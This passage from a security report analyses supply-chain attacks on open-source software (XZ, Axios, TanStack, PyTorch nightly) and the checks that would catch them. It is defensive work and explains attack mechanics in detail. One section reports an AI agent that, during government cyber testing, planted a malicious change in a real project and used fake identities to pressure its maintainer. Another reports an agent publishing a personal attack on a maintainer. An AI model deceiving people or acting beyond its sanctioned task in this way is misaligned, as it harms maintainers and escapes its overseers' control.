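Nealon considers both queries good enough to decide whom to look at more closely. They are useful for narrowing about 2,000 people down to a handful. But Nealon chose the criteria after reading about Jia Tan and tested them on data that included him, so finding him is weak evidence that they would catch the next attacker, who may behave differently. The workload also grows with the number of packages. At the same rate, three false alarms in 20 projects would become about 45 in a training stack with 300 packages, possibly with no attacker among them.

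Nealon cleared the false alarms with facts from outside the contribution data. One person had been contributing since before the project moved to GitHub. Another had become the principal maintainer of PCRE2, a text-matching library, after meeting the previous maintainer in person, and Nealon could confirm the new maintainer's employer. In the contribution data, this maintainer looked more suspicious than Jia Tan, with a first unreviewed merge after two months and 43 in total. The queries can find people who gain influence quickly, but someone still has to investigate who those people are.

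Welsh and colleagues tried a wider set of signals. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time they edited a file, compared with 47 for Collin. The difference was greatest around the time of the attack. Jia Tan's centrality in a network linking authors to the files they changed also peaked in the same periods. The larger changes may partly reflect the translation work, since new translations can fill hundreds of lines without affecting the program. Welsh and colleagues propose watching such signals together to choose which code to inspect, which is more realistic than using them to identify attackers.

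Reading Jia Tan's commits would also have been an unreliable check, because very few were malicious. Collin reviewed nearly three years of Jia Tan's work and confirmed only eight malicious commits, according to *Wolves in the Repository*. Nealon's figures imply that Jia Tan wrote about 500 commits, so about 1.6% were malicious. A reviewer who picked 20 of the 500 at random would have had roughly a 28% chance of including at least one malicious commit, and might not have recognised it, because the attacker had disguised the most important code as test data. Part of the attack was only in the release archive, not in the repository.

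### Two weeks to take over Axios

An attacker who can steal a maintainer's account doesn't need to become a maintainer. In March 2026 someone stole the account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. The two release lines that the attacker compromised normally have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Google's threat intelligence group.

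The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of the attack, which Solar Designer (2026) quotes at length in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the attack, somebody contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company, using the founder's likeness and the company's branding. The attackers invited him to a Slack workspace with plausible posts and with profiles, including some of other open-source maintainers, that he now presumes were fake. They then scheduled a video meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine and access to his npm credentials. Saayman said they had tailored the approach "specifically to me" (The Hacker News, 2026).

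The first malicious version of Axios appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second about forty minutes later. Outsiders noticed around 01:00 and reported the problem on GitHub, but the attacker deleted their reports using Saayman's account. Another maintainer raised the alarm publicly and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15. At the normal rate, people would have downloaded the two release lines roughly three million times in those three hours, but only installers that accepted the newest version would have received the malicious code. OpenAI was among the companies affected, as a later section describes.

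The second Axios maintainer could do little from inside the project. According to Datadog Security Labs, the stolen account had higher permissions than the second maintainer's, so they could neither remove its access nor stop the attacker from undoing repairs. The ranking in the previous section counts having more than one maintainer in a project's favour, but only one Axios maintainer had the permissions needed to control access.

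Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, its label for a financially motivated group with links to North Korea that has been active since at least 2018. Larsen and colleagues base this on the malware, an updated version of a tool the group had used before, and on connections to servers and a VPN node from its earlier operations. This attribution is far stronger than any for XZ. Shared tools can mislead, but here the malware and the network connections both point to the same group, and Saayman noted that the deception closely matched a method Google had already described for it.

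The Axios attackers gained access in about two weeks, while Jia Tan took more than a year, and they reached a much larger audience. But npm and the other maintainers shut them out within hours. Jia Tan's access lasted fifteen months from the first direct commit, and the malicious releases stayed public for 33 days. The Axios method would make more sense for an attacker who wants passwords today, but someone who wants to be inside a system when a particular model finishes training would have more reason to choose Jia Tan's slower one.

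### An AI agent that used false identities

People had to keep up the deception in both of these cases. In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar without being told to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes the case in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). AISI had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 concluded that a real, unrelated open-source project could help it finish the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to that project and used several false identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

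Two people who read the code stopped the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies one as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned the maintainer that the change was malicious. Two accounts, both run by the agent, argued back, and one claimed to be a user of the project who had independently reviewed the code and found it helpful. Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request.

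AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort rather than separate attacks.

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards that the public versions have. In some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

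It was also unclear whether the agent knew its targets were real, but two follow-up reports in October made ignorance look like a weaker excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" in its own assessment and reported that newer models began the same attack far less often when the company replayed the scenario.

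An AI agent has already put pressure on a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library that many machine-learning teams use. According to Anthropic, after he rejected the autonomous agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. As far as is known, the agent was not trying to plant malware, but Kumar and Ens could have used the same method.

These agents were quick and rather clumsy. The one in AISI's test worked over about four days and gave itself away with code that a student could recognise as malicious, whereas Jia Tan submitted nothing harmful for more than two years. Nobody has documented an AI agent running a campaign that long. Still, much of what Jia Tan did to earn trust was translation, documentation and small fixes, which current models do easily, and keeping several personas in character now takes very little effort. Projects should expect more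 attempts than they would from the history of XZ alone, and they will have to judge contributors by something other than how much helpful work they do.

### What a project can do before it hands over power

Requiring a second person to approve every change, the usual first suggestion, helps only if that person has a history that the first could not have created, and if the review includes test files and the release archive. XZ had only two maintainers, so Jia Tan's natural reviewer was Collin, who was already overstretched and trusted Jia Tan. Collin reworked Hans Jansen's patches himself before Jia Tan merged them, and the backdoor still made use of them later. An attacker can also supply the second reviewer, as AISI's agent tried to do.

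The Axios case suggests that at least two people should be able to stop a project from publishing in an emergency, even if one of them is normally junior. But if every maintainer had full power to remove the others, a thief with one stolen account could lock everybody else out. It is safer to let any maintainer freeze releases but require two to publish a release or change who has access.

Paying maintainers deals with the weakness Jia Tan exploited. Collin had written in public that he was unwell, unpaid and short of time, which made an offer of free help hard to refuse. If he had been paid for even one day a week, he could have worked through the patches himself, or chosen a helper without strangers rushing him. Payment wouldn't have protected Saayman, since a salaried engineer can join a fake meeting as easily as a volunteer. *Wolves in the Repository* recommends steadier funding and shared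 governance, so that a critical project does not depend on one person's health. XZ has moved in that direction since the attack. A long-term contributor to the Gentoo Linux distribution has become its second main maintainer, and the project is more active than before Jia Tan arrived.

Checks on identity are harder to get right. A video call is no longer a reliable test, since the people who deceived Saayman staged a whole meeting and copied a real founder's likeness. Meeting in person is better evidence, as is confirming someone's job through a contact that the candidate did not provide. A government could still send a real employee with real papers, but such checks would have forced the people behind Jia Tan to have someone appear under that name, and would have given investigators leads.

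### What a company that depends on the project can do

A company can't choose who maintains somebody else's project, but it can decide how much to rely on that project. If its security team had reviewed liblzma in March 2023, just after Jia Tan's first release, it would have found a newcomer publishing releases, merging their own changes and receiving the bug reports, after a campaign by accounts with no other history. The team would have found almost nothing about Jia Tan beyond the code and messages. These findings would have justified keeping the project's maintainer score at 3 and asking Collin how well he knew his new colleague, though not making an accusation.

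The team could also have stayed on version 5.4.1, Collin's last release, until someone independent had examined the newer ones. This would have kept the backdoor out, but for nearly a year the company would have had to copy over any security fixes by hand while every new release looked fine. Few teams would have kept that up. A more practical plan is to accept new versions but pay someone to compare each release archive with its public source. For a small library like XZ, this takes far less work than maintaining the library.

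A company can go further and fork the project, which means copying the source and maintaining its own version. Forking removes the newcomer's power over future releases, but the company must make all the repairs itself and choose a version it trusts to start from. When Debian withdrew the malicious version, it went back to 5.4.5, which came out after Jia Tan had taken over the releases. The later review found that all the malicious commits dated from 2024, so the choice turned out to be safe, but Debian could not have known this then. A fork by one company also loses the outside users who might notice a fault. Forking makes sense for very little in a training stack beyond components that run with high privileges and rarely change.

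Lending the project an engineer often costs less than either. The engineer can review changes and releases within the project, which benefits everyone who uses it, and the maintainer gets a colleague whose employer can be confirmed by outsiders. Some maintainers may reasonably worry that a large company will gain influence this way, so it works best when several companies contribute.

### The objection that suspicion drives volunteers away

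All these measures make contributing harder for newcomers, nearly all of whom are honest. *Wolves in the Repository* says that too much scrutiny alienates valuable contributors and slows the project, while too little leaves it open to attack. Nealon adds that people have legitimate reasons to use a pseudonym or to have little presence online, and asks investigators not to presume bad intent. Requiring proof of identity for even minor fixes would drive contributors away and leave the project short of help, which is the problem Jia Tan exploited.

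The best reply is to attach the checks to powers and leave ordinary contributions alone. Anyone could still send patches under any name, but publishing a release would need two people. A project could write this rule down before it had a particular candidate in mind, so that nobody had to take it as an insult. The rule might keep a pseudonymous volunteer from ever getting sole control of releases, but it would apply equally to the founder.

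This reply works less well for the smallest projects, which have no second person to ask. Collin was in that position in 2022, and advice to find another trusted maintainer would have sounded to him much like the emails from Kumar and Ens. For projects like his, the companies and distributions that use the code have to provide the extra person.

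## How the XZ backdoor was hidden and found, and how to check a release against its source

By early 2024 Jia Tan could accept changes to XZ Utils and publish its releases. The attacker split the backdoor to hide it from anyone who read the source code and from the Linux distributions that compiled it. They disguised most of the malicious code as test data in the public repository and put the script that activated it only in the release archive.

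### How the backdoor worked

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several binary test files, which are unreadable as text, to the repository. A compression library needs files like these, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it copes with bad input. According to text in the project's README from long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the test files by hand in a hex editor (a tool for changing individual bytes), and no better source existed. Two of the new files contained the backdoor in encoded form. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the public warning about the attack, Freund (2024) pointed out that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used either file.

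The release archive came out the next day with a build file, build-to-host.m4, that was missing from the repository. XZ's build tools copy many standard helper files into each archive, so the extra file was not suspicious in itself, but the attacker had modified this one. According to Lins and colleagues, Jia Tan had also put the file's name on the repository's ignore list so that it would not be added to the repository by accident. The archives that GitHub generates directly from the repository lacked the file. The four archives that Jia Tan uploaded by hand contained it, and each came with a signature file. A valid signature showed only that the archive came from the person entitled to publish it, who was the attacker.

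When someone prepared to compile XZ from one of these archives, the modified file swapped certain bytes in the supposedly corrupt test file, which restored it to a normal compressed file containing a script. That script cut pieces out of the second test file and decoded them into further instructions, which added precompiled code to liblzma. A person who read all of XZ's C source would have found none of this code.

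The backdoor checked its surroundings twice, once while the library was being built and again when a program loaded it.

| When | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 64-bit x86 Linux, with the GCC compiler and GNU linker | Covers most Linux servers |
| Build | The build is producing a Debian or RPM package | A developer who compiles XZ privately gets a clean library |
| Loading | The program is the SSH server, at its usual path | Other programs that use liblzma behave normally |
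| Loading | The setting that describes a text terminal is absent | The backdoor stays off if someone starts the server by hand |
| Loading | Certain debugging settings and tools are absent | Investigators see normal behaviour |

Freund thought the second condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

The backdoor took control through GNU indirect functions (ifunc), which let a library contain several versions of one function. When the library loads, a small piece of code called a resolver picks the best version for the processor. XZ used ifunc to choose the fastest way to compute checksums, in code that "Hans Jansen" had contributed.

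Ifunc was valuable to the attacker because its resolvers run before the SSH server locks the table that holds the addresses of the library functions it calls. The server fills in this table as it starts, then makes it read-only to protect against tampering. The attacker replaced XZ's resolvers with code that searched the server's memory and waited until the address of RSA_public_decrypt, a function the server uses to check the keys of people who log in, was about to be entered. The code then put the backdoor's address there instead.

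The SSH server, which handles remote logins, loaded liblzma only indirectly, through libsystemd. Distributions had linked the server to libsystemd so that it could notify systemd, the program that manages services, when it was ready. The server never used liblzma to compress anything.

During a login attempt, the backdoor looked for a command hidden in the certificate that the connecting computer sent. It ran the command only if the sender held a particular private key. Otherwise, the server carried out its ordinary login check. Whoever held the key could run any command on the server with full administrator rights, without logging in. Nobody else could use the backdoor or find infected servers by sending them test commands.

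### Five weeks from release to discovery

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February, and Gentoo Linux users began seeing programs crash the same day. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes these crashes to a genuine bug in the new ifunc code, since Gentoo doesn't modify its SSH server and didn't have the backdoor. Debian added the release to its development version two days later.

On 28 February a change under Jia Tan's name added a small typo to the test that decides whether XZ can use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program limit its own permissions. The test then always failed, so XZ always built without Landlock. This affected the xz command but not liblzma, so it did not help the SSH attack. Jia Tan may have been preparing something else, but nobody has established what.

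The next day a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically. The developer wanted to reduce the number of libraries libsystemd needs and seems not to have known about the backdoor. The change, which the systemd project accepted on 5 March, would have blocked the backdoor's route into the SSH server in every distribution that adopted it. Developers had mentioned the idea publicly in January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker anticipated the change and hurried the release.

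Meanwhile Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had started to report errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors, first seen on 4 March, pointed to the function through which the backdoor started. Jia Tan fixed the real ifunc bug on 5 March and committed a false fix for the Valgrind errors on 8 March. The next day Jia Tan committed the true fix, which replaced the two test files. Jia Tan said that the original files had been made from random data and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1, with the repaired backdoor, came out the same day.

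Freund found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins that used a lot of processor time on a Debian development system. When he timed a login attempt for a user who did not exist, the server refused it in 0.299 seconds with the older library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The extra half second came from the backdoor searching through the server's memory.

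He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package. Because of the conditions in the table above, the slowdown vanished when he started the server outside systemd, so he had to work out which settings brought it back. He then recorded which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor on and off, found where the two recordings differed, and traced the backdoor to the archive.

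Freund reported the problem privately on 28 March. Debian went back to older code that day, and Freund published his warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta had already shipped the backdoored library, but most stable distributions had not. On 30 March, Debian stopped the machines that build its packages and reinstalled them, in case the malicious library had affected them.

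### Whether openness worked or luck did

Beaumont's essay on the attack, published two days after the warning, has the words "caught by chance" in its title. Others saw the episode as a success for open source because the backdoor was found before it reached most servers.

The discovery was arguably lucky. Nobody found the backdoor by reviewing the source, although the repository was public. Freund found it because it was slow and caused memory errors, and a better programmer could have avoided both. The attacker had already fixed some of the errors in 5.6.1. If the backdoor had run faster and gone unnoticed for a few more weeks, the backdoored library might have entered stable releases and stayed there for years. Known cases exclude attacks that remain undetected, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks fail.

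The case for crediting openness is good for everything that happened after Freund noticed the half-second delay. He had no connection to XZ, but he could still get the source, compare it with the archive, read the build files and study Jia Tan's messages about the errors. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could have complained to the vendor and waited. Openness had also made the attacker's work harder for a month before that. Gentoo's users, Red Hat's testers and the systemd developers were each examining something close to the backdoor for their own reasons, and Jia Tan had to respond to all of them in public.

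I think people noticed the XZ backdoor by luck, and openness then determined how quickly they could prove their suspicion. Noticing matters more for a company, because an investigation only starts once somebody has noticed something. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 was also discovered because of its author's mistake, which crashed an engineer's machine. A company that relies on such mistakes will miss careful attackers, so it needs checks that would detect even a backdoor without bugs.

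### Which checks would have caught it

| Check | How it works | Result for XZ 5.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Archive against repository | Lists files that differ between the two | Would have exposed the script, if someone examined the extra build file |
| Building from source control | Ignores the archive and compiles the repository | Would have left the backdoor inactive, without revealing it |
| Reproducible build | Builds the same source twice and compares the results | Would have missed it if both builds used the archive |
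| Provenance attestation | Records which source and build system made a package | Would have helped only if users had required one |
| Human review | People read each change | Probably would have missed it |
| Limits on the build | Restricts which files each build step may read | Would have caught it, with the right rule |
| Review by AI models | A model examines the code or the compiled library | GPT-5 caught it in a later test |

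Comparing the archive with the repository is the most direct of these checks, because the attacker depended on the difference between them. A plain comparison would have listed many legitimate files, because the build tools add them to the archive. The reviewer would then have needed to compare each helper file with the original in the project it came from. Freund did this for build-to-host.m4 and found a line that the original did not contain. A program can do nearly all of this tedious work, and such a program would have flagged 5.6.0 on the day of release.

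Building from source control removes the need to compare the release with its source. For XZ, it also leaves out the script, without which the two test files are unused data. Arch Linux switched its XZ package to this method on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku did the same two days later. But an attacker who knows a distribution builds this way will put the script in the repository. Jia Tan had permission to do so, but the script would then have appeared in the public history, where anyone could have asked what it was for.

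A **reproducible build** produces an identical file each time someone runs it on the same source. This is a strong defence against a hacked build machine, because a clean machine elsewhere will produce a different file. It would have done little against XZ, because two Debian machines building from the malicious archive would both have met the backdoor's conditions and produced the same infected library, and the match would have looked reassuring. Comparing the builds would have exposed the backdoor only if one of them had started from the repository instead of the archive.

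### Attestations, and what they would have changed

A **provenance attestation** is a signed statement of which source and which build system produced a package. The SLSA framework grades these attestations by level. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the statement. Level 3 also isolates each build, so that it can't interfere with another or reach the signing key.

Jia Tan built the XZ archives personally, and distributions accepted them because a maintainer had signed them. If distributions had required a build attested to come from the public repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit the malicious script there publicly instead of adding it only to the archive. Building directly from source control would have had the same effect. An attestation does not show whether the source itself contains malicious code.

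### Human review

Reviewers had several chances to notice suspicious changes and appear to have missed them. Lasse Collin is listed as the person who committed the Landlock error, although the attacker may have forged his name. In November 2021, reviewers of the archive library libarchive accepted a change in which Jia Tan replaced a safe printing function with a less safe one. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether that change was related to the later attack.

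Some approvals involved little review. When Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz service to switch off ifunc in its tests of XZ, a bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a registered contact for XZ. Google's staff approved it quickly. A Google engineer later explained that developers can choose which parts of their project the service tests.

Reviewers could still have asked whether any test used the test files. A test file that no test uses has no reason to be in the repository, and a reviewer can notice this without understanding its contents. Projects can also require a script that generates each binary file. Jia Tan justified the replacement files by saying that a fixed starting value would make them reproducible, which gave reviewers a reason to ask for the script.

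### Limiting what the build may read

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) tests a way to automate that kind of suspicion. Its tool, Foreman, takes a short description of a project's build steps and the files each step may use, then warns when a step breaks those limits. For XZ, the description barred the compile step from the test file folder. Foreman's two warnings identified the two files that contained the backdoor.

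The rule makes sense for almost any project, since compiling a library should not require its test data. It also contains nothing about how the XZ backdoor worked. But the researchers wrote it after the attack, when they knew which folder had held the hidden code. An attacker who expected such a rule could hide the code in a file that the compiler has to read, such as a table of numbers. Someone also has to describe the build steps of every package, which is a lot of work for a training stack with hundreds of packages.

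### Review by AI models

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI models could find the backdoor in compiled code. The researchers built liblzma from the malicious version 5.6.0 and from a clean version, 5.4.7. A model summarised how each function differed between the two builds and gave the function a score. The model then judged from the summaries whether the new version was malicious. The researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini for both the summarising and the judging.

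| Who wrote the summaries | Verdict by GPT-5 | Verdict by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

GPT-5 reached the right answer from either set of summaries. GPT-5 mini described the suspicious functions well enough for GPT-5 to recognise the danger, but called its own summaries benign. The smaller model therefore had trouble judging the summaries, so a company that uses a cheap model to read code could pass its summaries to a stronger model.

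The result is encouraging because the models worked from the compiled library, where the attacker's split between archive and repository no longer hid anything. But the test covers only one famous attack, which had been public for well over a year by then, so the models may have learned about it in training. Both models are now more than a year old. Newer ones should analyze compiled code better, but their training data will also include more about XZ. A fair test would need backdoors that nobody has written about, mixed with many legitimate updates.

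The honest updates matter because they determine how many false alarms a team must deal with. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company uses 300 packages, each with ten releases a year, and a model wrongly flags 1% of clean releases. The company would get about 30 false alarms a year. If one of the 3,000 releases were malicious and the model caught it, about one alarm in 31 would be real. A security team could manage that. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the team would get about 300 false alarms a year, and people would probably start to dismiss them.

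### TanStack: malicious packages with valid attestations

The XZ attacker avoided the public build process, but in May 2026 another attacker used that of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. TanStack published its packages on npm through a feature called trusted publishing. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow (a file of automated build steps) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish that lasts only minutes. The project therefore has no permanent publishing password for anyone to steal.

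TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how the attacker got around this by combining three weaknesses.

1. On 11 May the attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the repository. One of TanStack's workflows measured how each proposed change affected the size of the packages, and it ran automatically on code from strangers. It used a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs a workflow with the rights of the main repository and skips the approval normally needed for first-time contributors.

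2. The attacker's code altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. TanStack had given the workflow read-only permissions, but these did not apply to the cache, which the release workflow shared. At 11:31 UTC, two minutes after GitHub saved the altered cache, the attacker changed the pull request so that it showed no modified files, and closed it.

3. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. It loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's code. The code read the identity token from the memory of the build process and used it to publish directly to npm.

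The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, even though TanStack's workflow skipped its own publishing step because its tests had failed. An outside researcher reported the malicious versions at about 19:50.

Each malicious package contained a file of about 2.3 megabytes that ran during installation and searched for cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials. It also looked up which other npm packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of those. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that the attacker ran the file through an optional dependency listed in the package. The dependency seemed to come from TanStack's repository but pointed to the attacker's copy, which was possible because GitHub serves changes from every copy of a project under the original's address. The dependency ran the malicious file and then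 failed on purpose, so npm discarded it and left no trace of it in the folder of installed packages.

The resulting worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. A later section covers its effects on Mistral and OpenAI.

All 84 versions had valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), these correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, and users could not distinguish them from the attestations on legitimate releases. The attacker's code was running inside the build system, so the details the system recorded were accurate.

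Several reports said the packages had Level 3 attestations, which would have made the failure look worse. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. Level 3 forbids one build from planting entries in another's cache, which would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but its rules do name cache poisoning, so the reply is fair. Level 3 would still have left in place the unsafe trigger, which attackers can use to steal other credentials. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 means using a shared workflow that someone else controls, so users have to trust that person.

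Attackers had exploited the same weaknesses before. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes an attacker who used the same trigger and a poisoned cache against Ultralytics, whose software trains computer-vision models. In the TanStack attack, the code that read the token from memory was copied word for word from an attack in March 2025, including the credit line. TanStack considers itself lucky that researchers recognised the copied code quickly and that the broken tests made the attack easier to notice. It estimates that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

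TanStack has since removed the trigger, turned off its caches and pinned every outside action to a fixed version, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. In June 2026, GitHub updated its standard checkout step to block the unsafe use of the trigger, according to The Hacker News (2026). That month it also stopped workflows that handle untrusted code from writing to the shared cache, as *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) explains. These changes close the particular route used against TanStack.

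### What to look for in an attestation

Attackers have continued to publish malicious packages with valid attestations by other routes. On 1 June 2026, someone used a maintainer's stolen account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm in them. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how the attacker put a fake release workflow on temporary branches (separate lines of development) and published from there. The attacker never touched Red Hat's main branch, which was protected. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

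Attestations are more useful when users check their contents. A rule that accepts only packages built from the main branch should have rejected the Red Hat packages, but it would have accepted TanStack's. Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages ended in failure. Standard SLSA tools don't check for this, but according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

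Attestations can also cover the source. Under SLSA 1.2, they can record whether a change was reviewed and who took part. For XZ, such a record would have shown that Jia Tan was merging their own work, which users could already have seen on GitHub. These records would be more useful to a company with hundreds of dependencies, because software can check every dependency against the same rule.

A flaw in npm's trusted publishing, made public in October 2026, shows that even the repository's name can mislead. npm identified the trusted repository by name and ignored the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. A malicious release would have had a valid attestation showing the old name. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, according to *npm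 Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). GitHub says it has fixed the problem, and npm now ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity when that configuration is first used to publish. It is unclear whether this covers older configurations, and nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

### Checking a release before it enters a training stack

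The oldest check on the list, comparing the package with its source, would have caught the TanStack compromise even though the attestations passed. The 2.3-megabyte file was in the published packages but not in TanStack's repository. The comparison would also have caught both malicious LiteLLM versions, which had no matching release in the public repository. A company can run the comparison in the following order.

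1. Download the package without installing it, since installation can run the package's code. The TanStack advisory gives an npm command that does this.

2. Find the exact commit (saved change) in the public repository that the release should come from. If there isn't one, stop and ask the project why.

3. List every file that is only in the package or differs from the repository.

4. Account for each difference. Files that a tool generated should come out the same when the company runs that version of the tool, and files copied from another project should match that project's original.

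5. Read whatever is left, along with any new dependencies and installation scripts. An AI model can do the first reading.

6. Check that the attestation, if there is one, names the expected repository, workflow and branch.

This procedure assumes that the repository can be trusted. If Jia Tan had put the activating script there, the package and the repository would have matched, and only the review in step 5 or a restriction on the build could have caught it. The comparison still forces an attacker to put such a script where the public can see it, which Jia Tan went to some trouble to avoid.

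Compiled packages need more work, because step 3 would compare machine code with source text. The company has to build the package itself from the repository and compare the result with the published package, or install its own build. SLSA recommends independent rebuilders for the same reason. A rebuilder compiles the public source on separate machines and publishes the result, so a poisoned cache at the original project doesn't affect it. A clean rebuild of TanStack would also have differed visibly from the malicious packages.

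Building torch from source takes considerable engineering time, as Red Hat found with the missing Triton requirement. A company that trains frontier models can spare the time to build torch and a few small libraries that run with high privileges, such as liblzma. It cannot build NVIDIA's closed components, such as cuDNN, from source. For those, it can confirm that the file is the one NVIDIA released, but it has to trust NVIDIA's own checks.

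## Controlling where a package is downloaded from, and what went wrong with PyTorch nightly builds

Checking a package against its source code doesn't help if the installer then fetches a different package with the same name. This happened to people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The attacker used dependency confusion, registering the name of a PyTorch dependency, torchtriton, on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it. Pip then installed the attacker's package instead of PyTorch's.

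### Why pip chose the impostor

PyTorch published its nightly builds on an index of its own, together with torchtriton, which contained the Triton compiler. It designed this index for use alongside PyPI, which supplied the general-purpose packages that torch also needs. In simplified form, the install command looked like this:

```
pip3 install --pre torch --extra-index-url PYTORCH_NIGHTLY_INDEX
```

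"--pre" allows unreleased versions, and "--extra-index-url" adds a second index to PyPI. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposed standard for preventing this kind of attack, explains how pip picks a file when it has several indexes. The steps for torchtriton were as follows.

1. pip read torch's requirements and found torchtriton among them.
2. It looked up that name on both indexes and put all the files it found into one list.
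3. It removed any files that didn't suit the machine. If the user had recorded hashes, it would also have removed files that didn't match them.
4. It took the best version left on the list, whichever index it came from.

The table works through the last two steps. The version numbers are invented, because PyTorch's statement doesn't give the real ones.

| | PyTorch's torchtriton | The impostor |
|---|---|---|
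| Index | PyTorch's nightly index | PyPI |
| Version | 2.0.0 | 3.0.0 |
| Runs on this Linux machine | Yes | Yes |
| Hash recorded by the user | None | None |
| Outcome | Ignored | Installed |

Pip had used the same rule to pick the right copy of torch a moment earlier. The newest torch on PyPI was 1.13.1, while the nightly builds were early versions of 2.0, so pip took the nightly build for its higher version number.

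PyTorch explained the outcome by saying that PyPI "takes precedence", which isn't quite how pip works. According to *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft that compares how Python installers treat multiple indexes, pip merges all the indexes before choosing a package and can't prefer one index over another. Naming PyTorch's index first in the command therefore wouldn't have fixed the problem.

pip's behaviour made sense for its original purpose. In the *PEP 708* thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant explains that pip's design assumes all indexes are equivalent copies. If one copy is out of date, taking the newest version from any of them is exactly right. The assumption fails when two unrelated people can publish under the same name on different indexes. Stufft traces the problem to the lack of any shared register of names, since "torchtriton" on PyPI and "torchtriton" on PyTorch's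 index were simply two different packages.

### What the impostor collected

The impostor package contained a malicious program that ran only when a Python program imported triton. PyTorch said that its own code did not import it by default, which probably protected some users. But the main attraction of version 2.0 was a new way of compiling models, which relied on Triton, so people who tried it on a GPU with the affected nightly builds would probably have loaded the impostor.

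Once running, the program recorded the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder, the DNS servers in use and all the environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. On training machines, these often include cloud keys and access tokens. The program also read the system's lists of known hosts and user accounts, the user's Git settings, everything in the SSH key folder, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more.

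It sent all this out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A program can hide data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs the DNS server for that domain can read it. Many networks allow these lookups even when they block other outgoing traffic. The method is slow, though, because a DNS name can have at most 253 characters. A 100-kilobyte file takes several hundred lookups.

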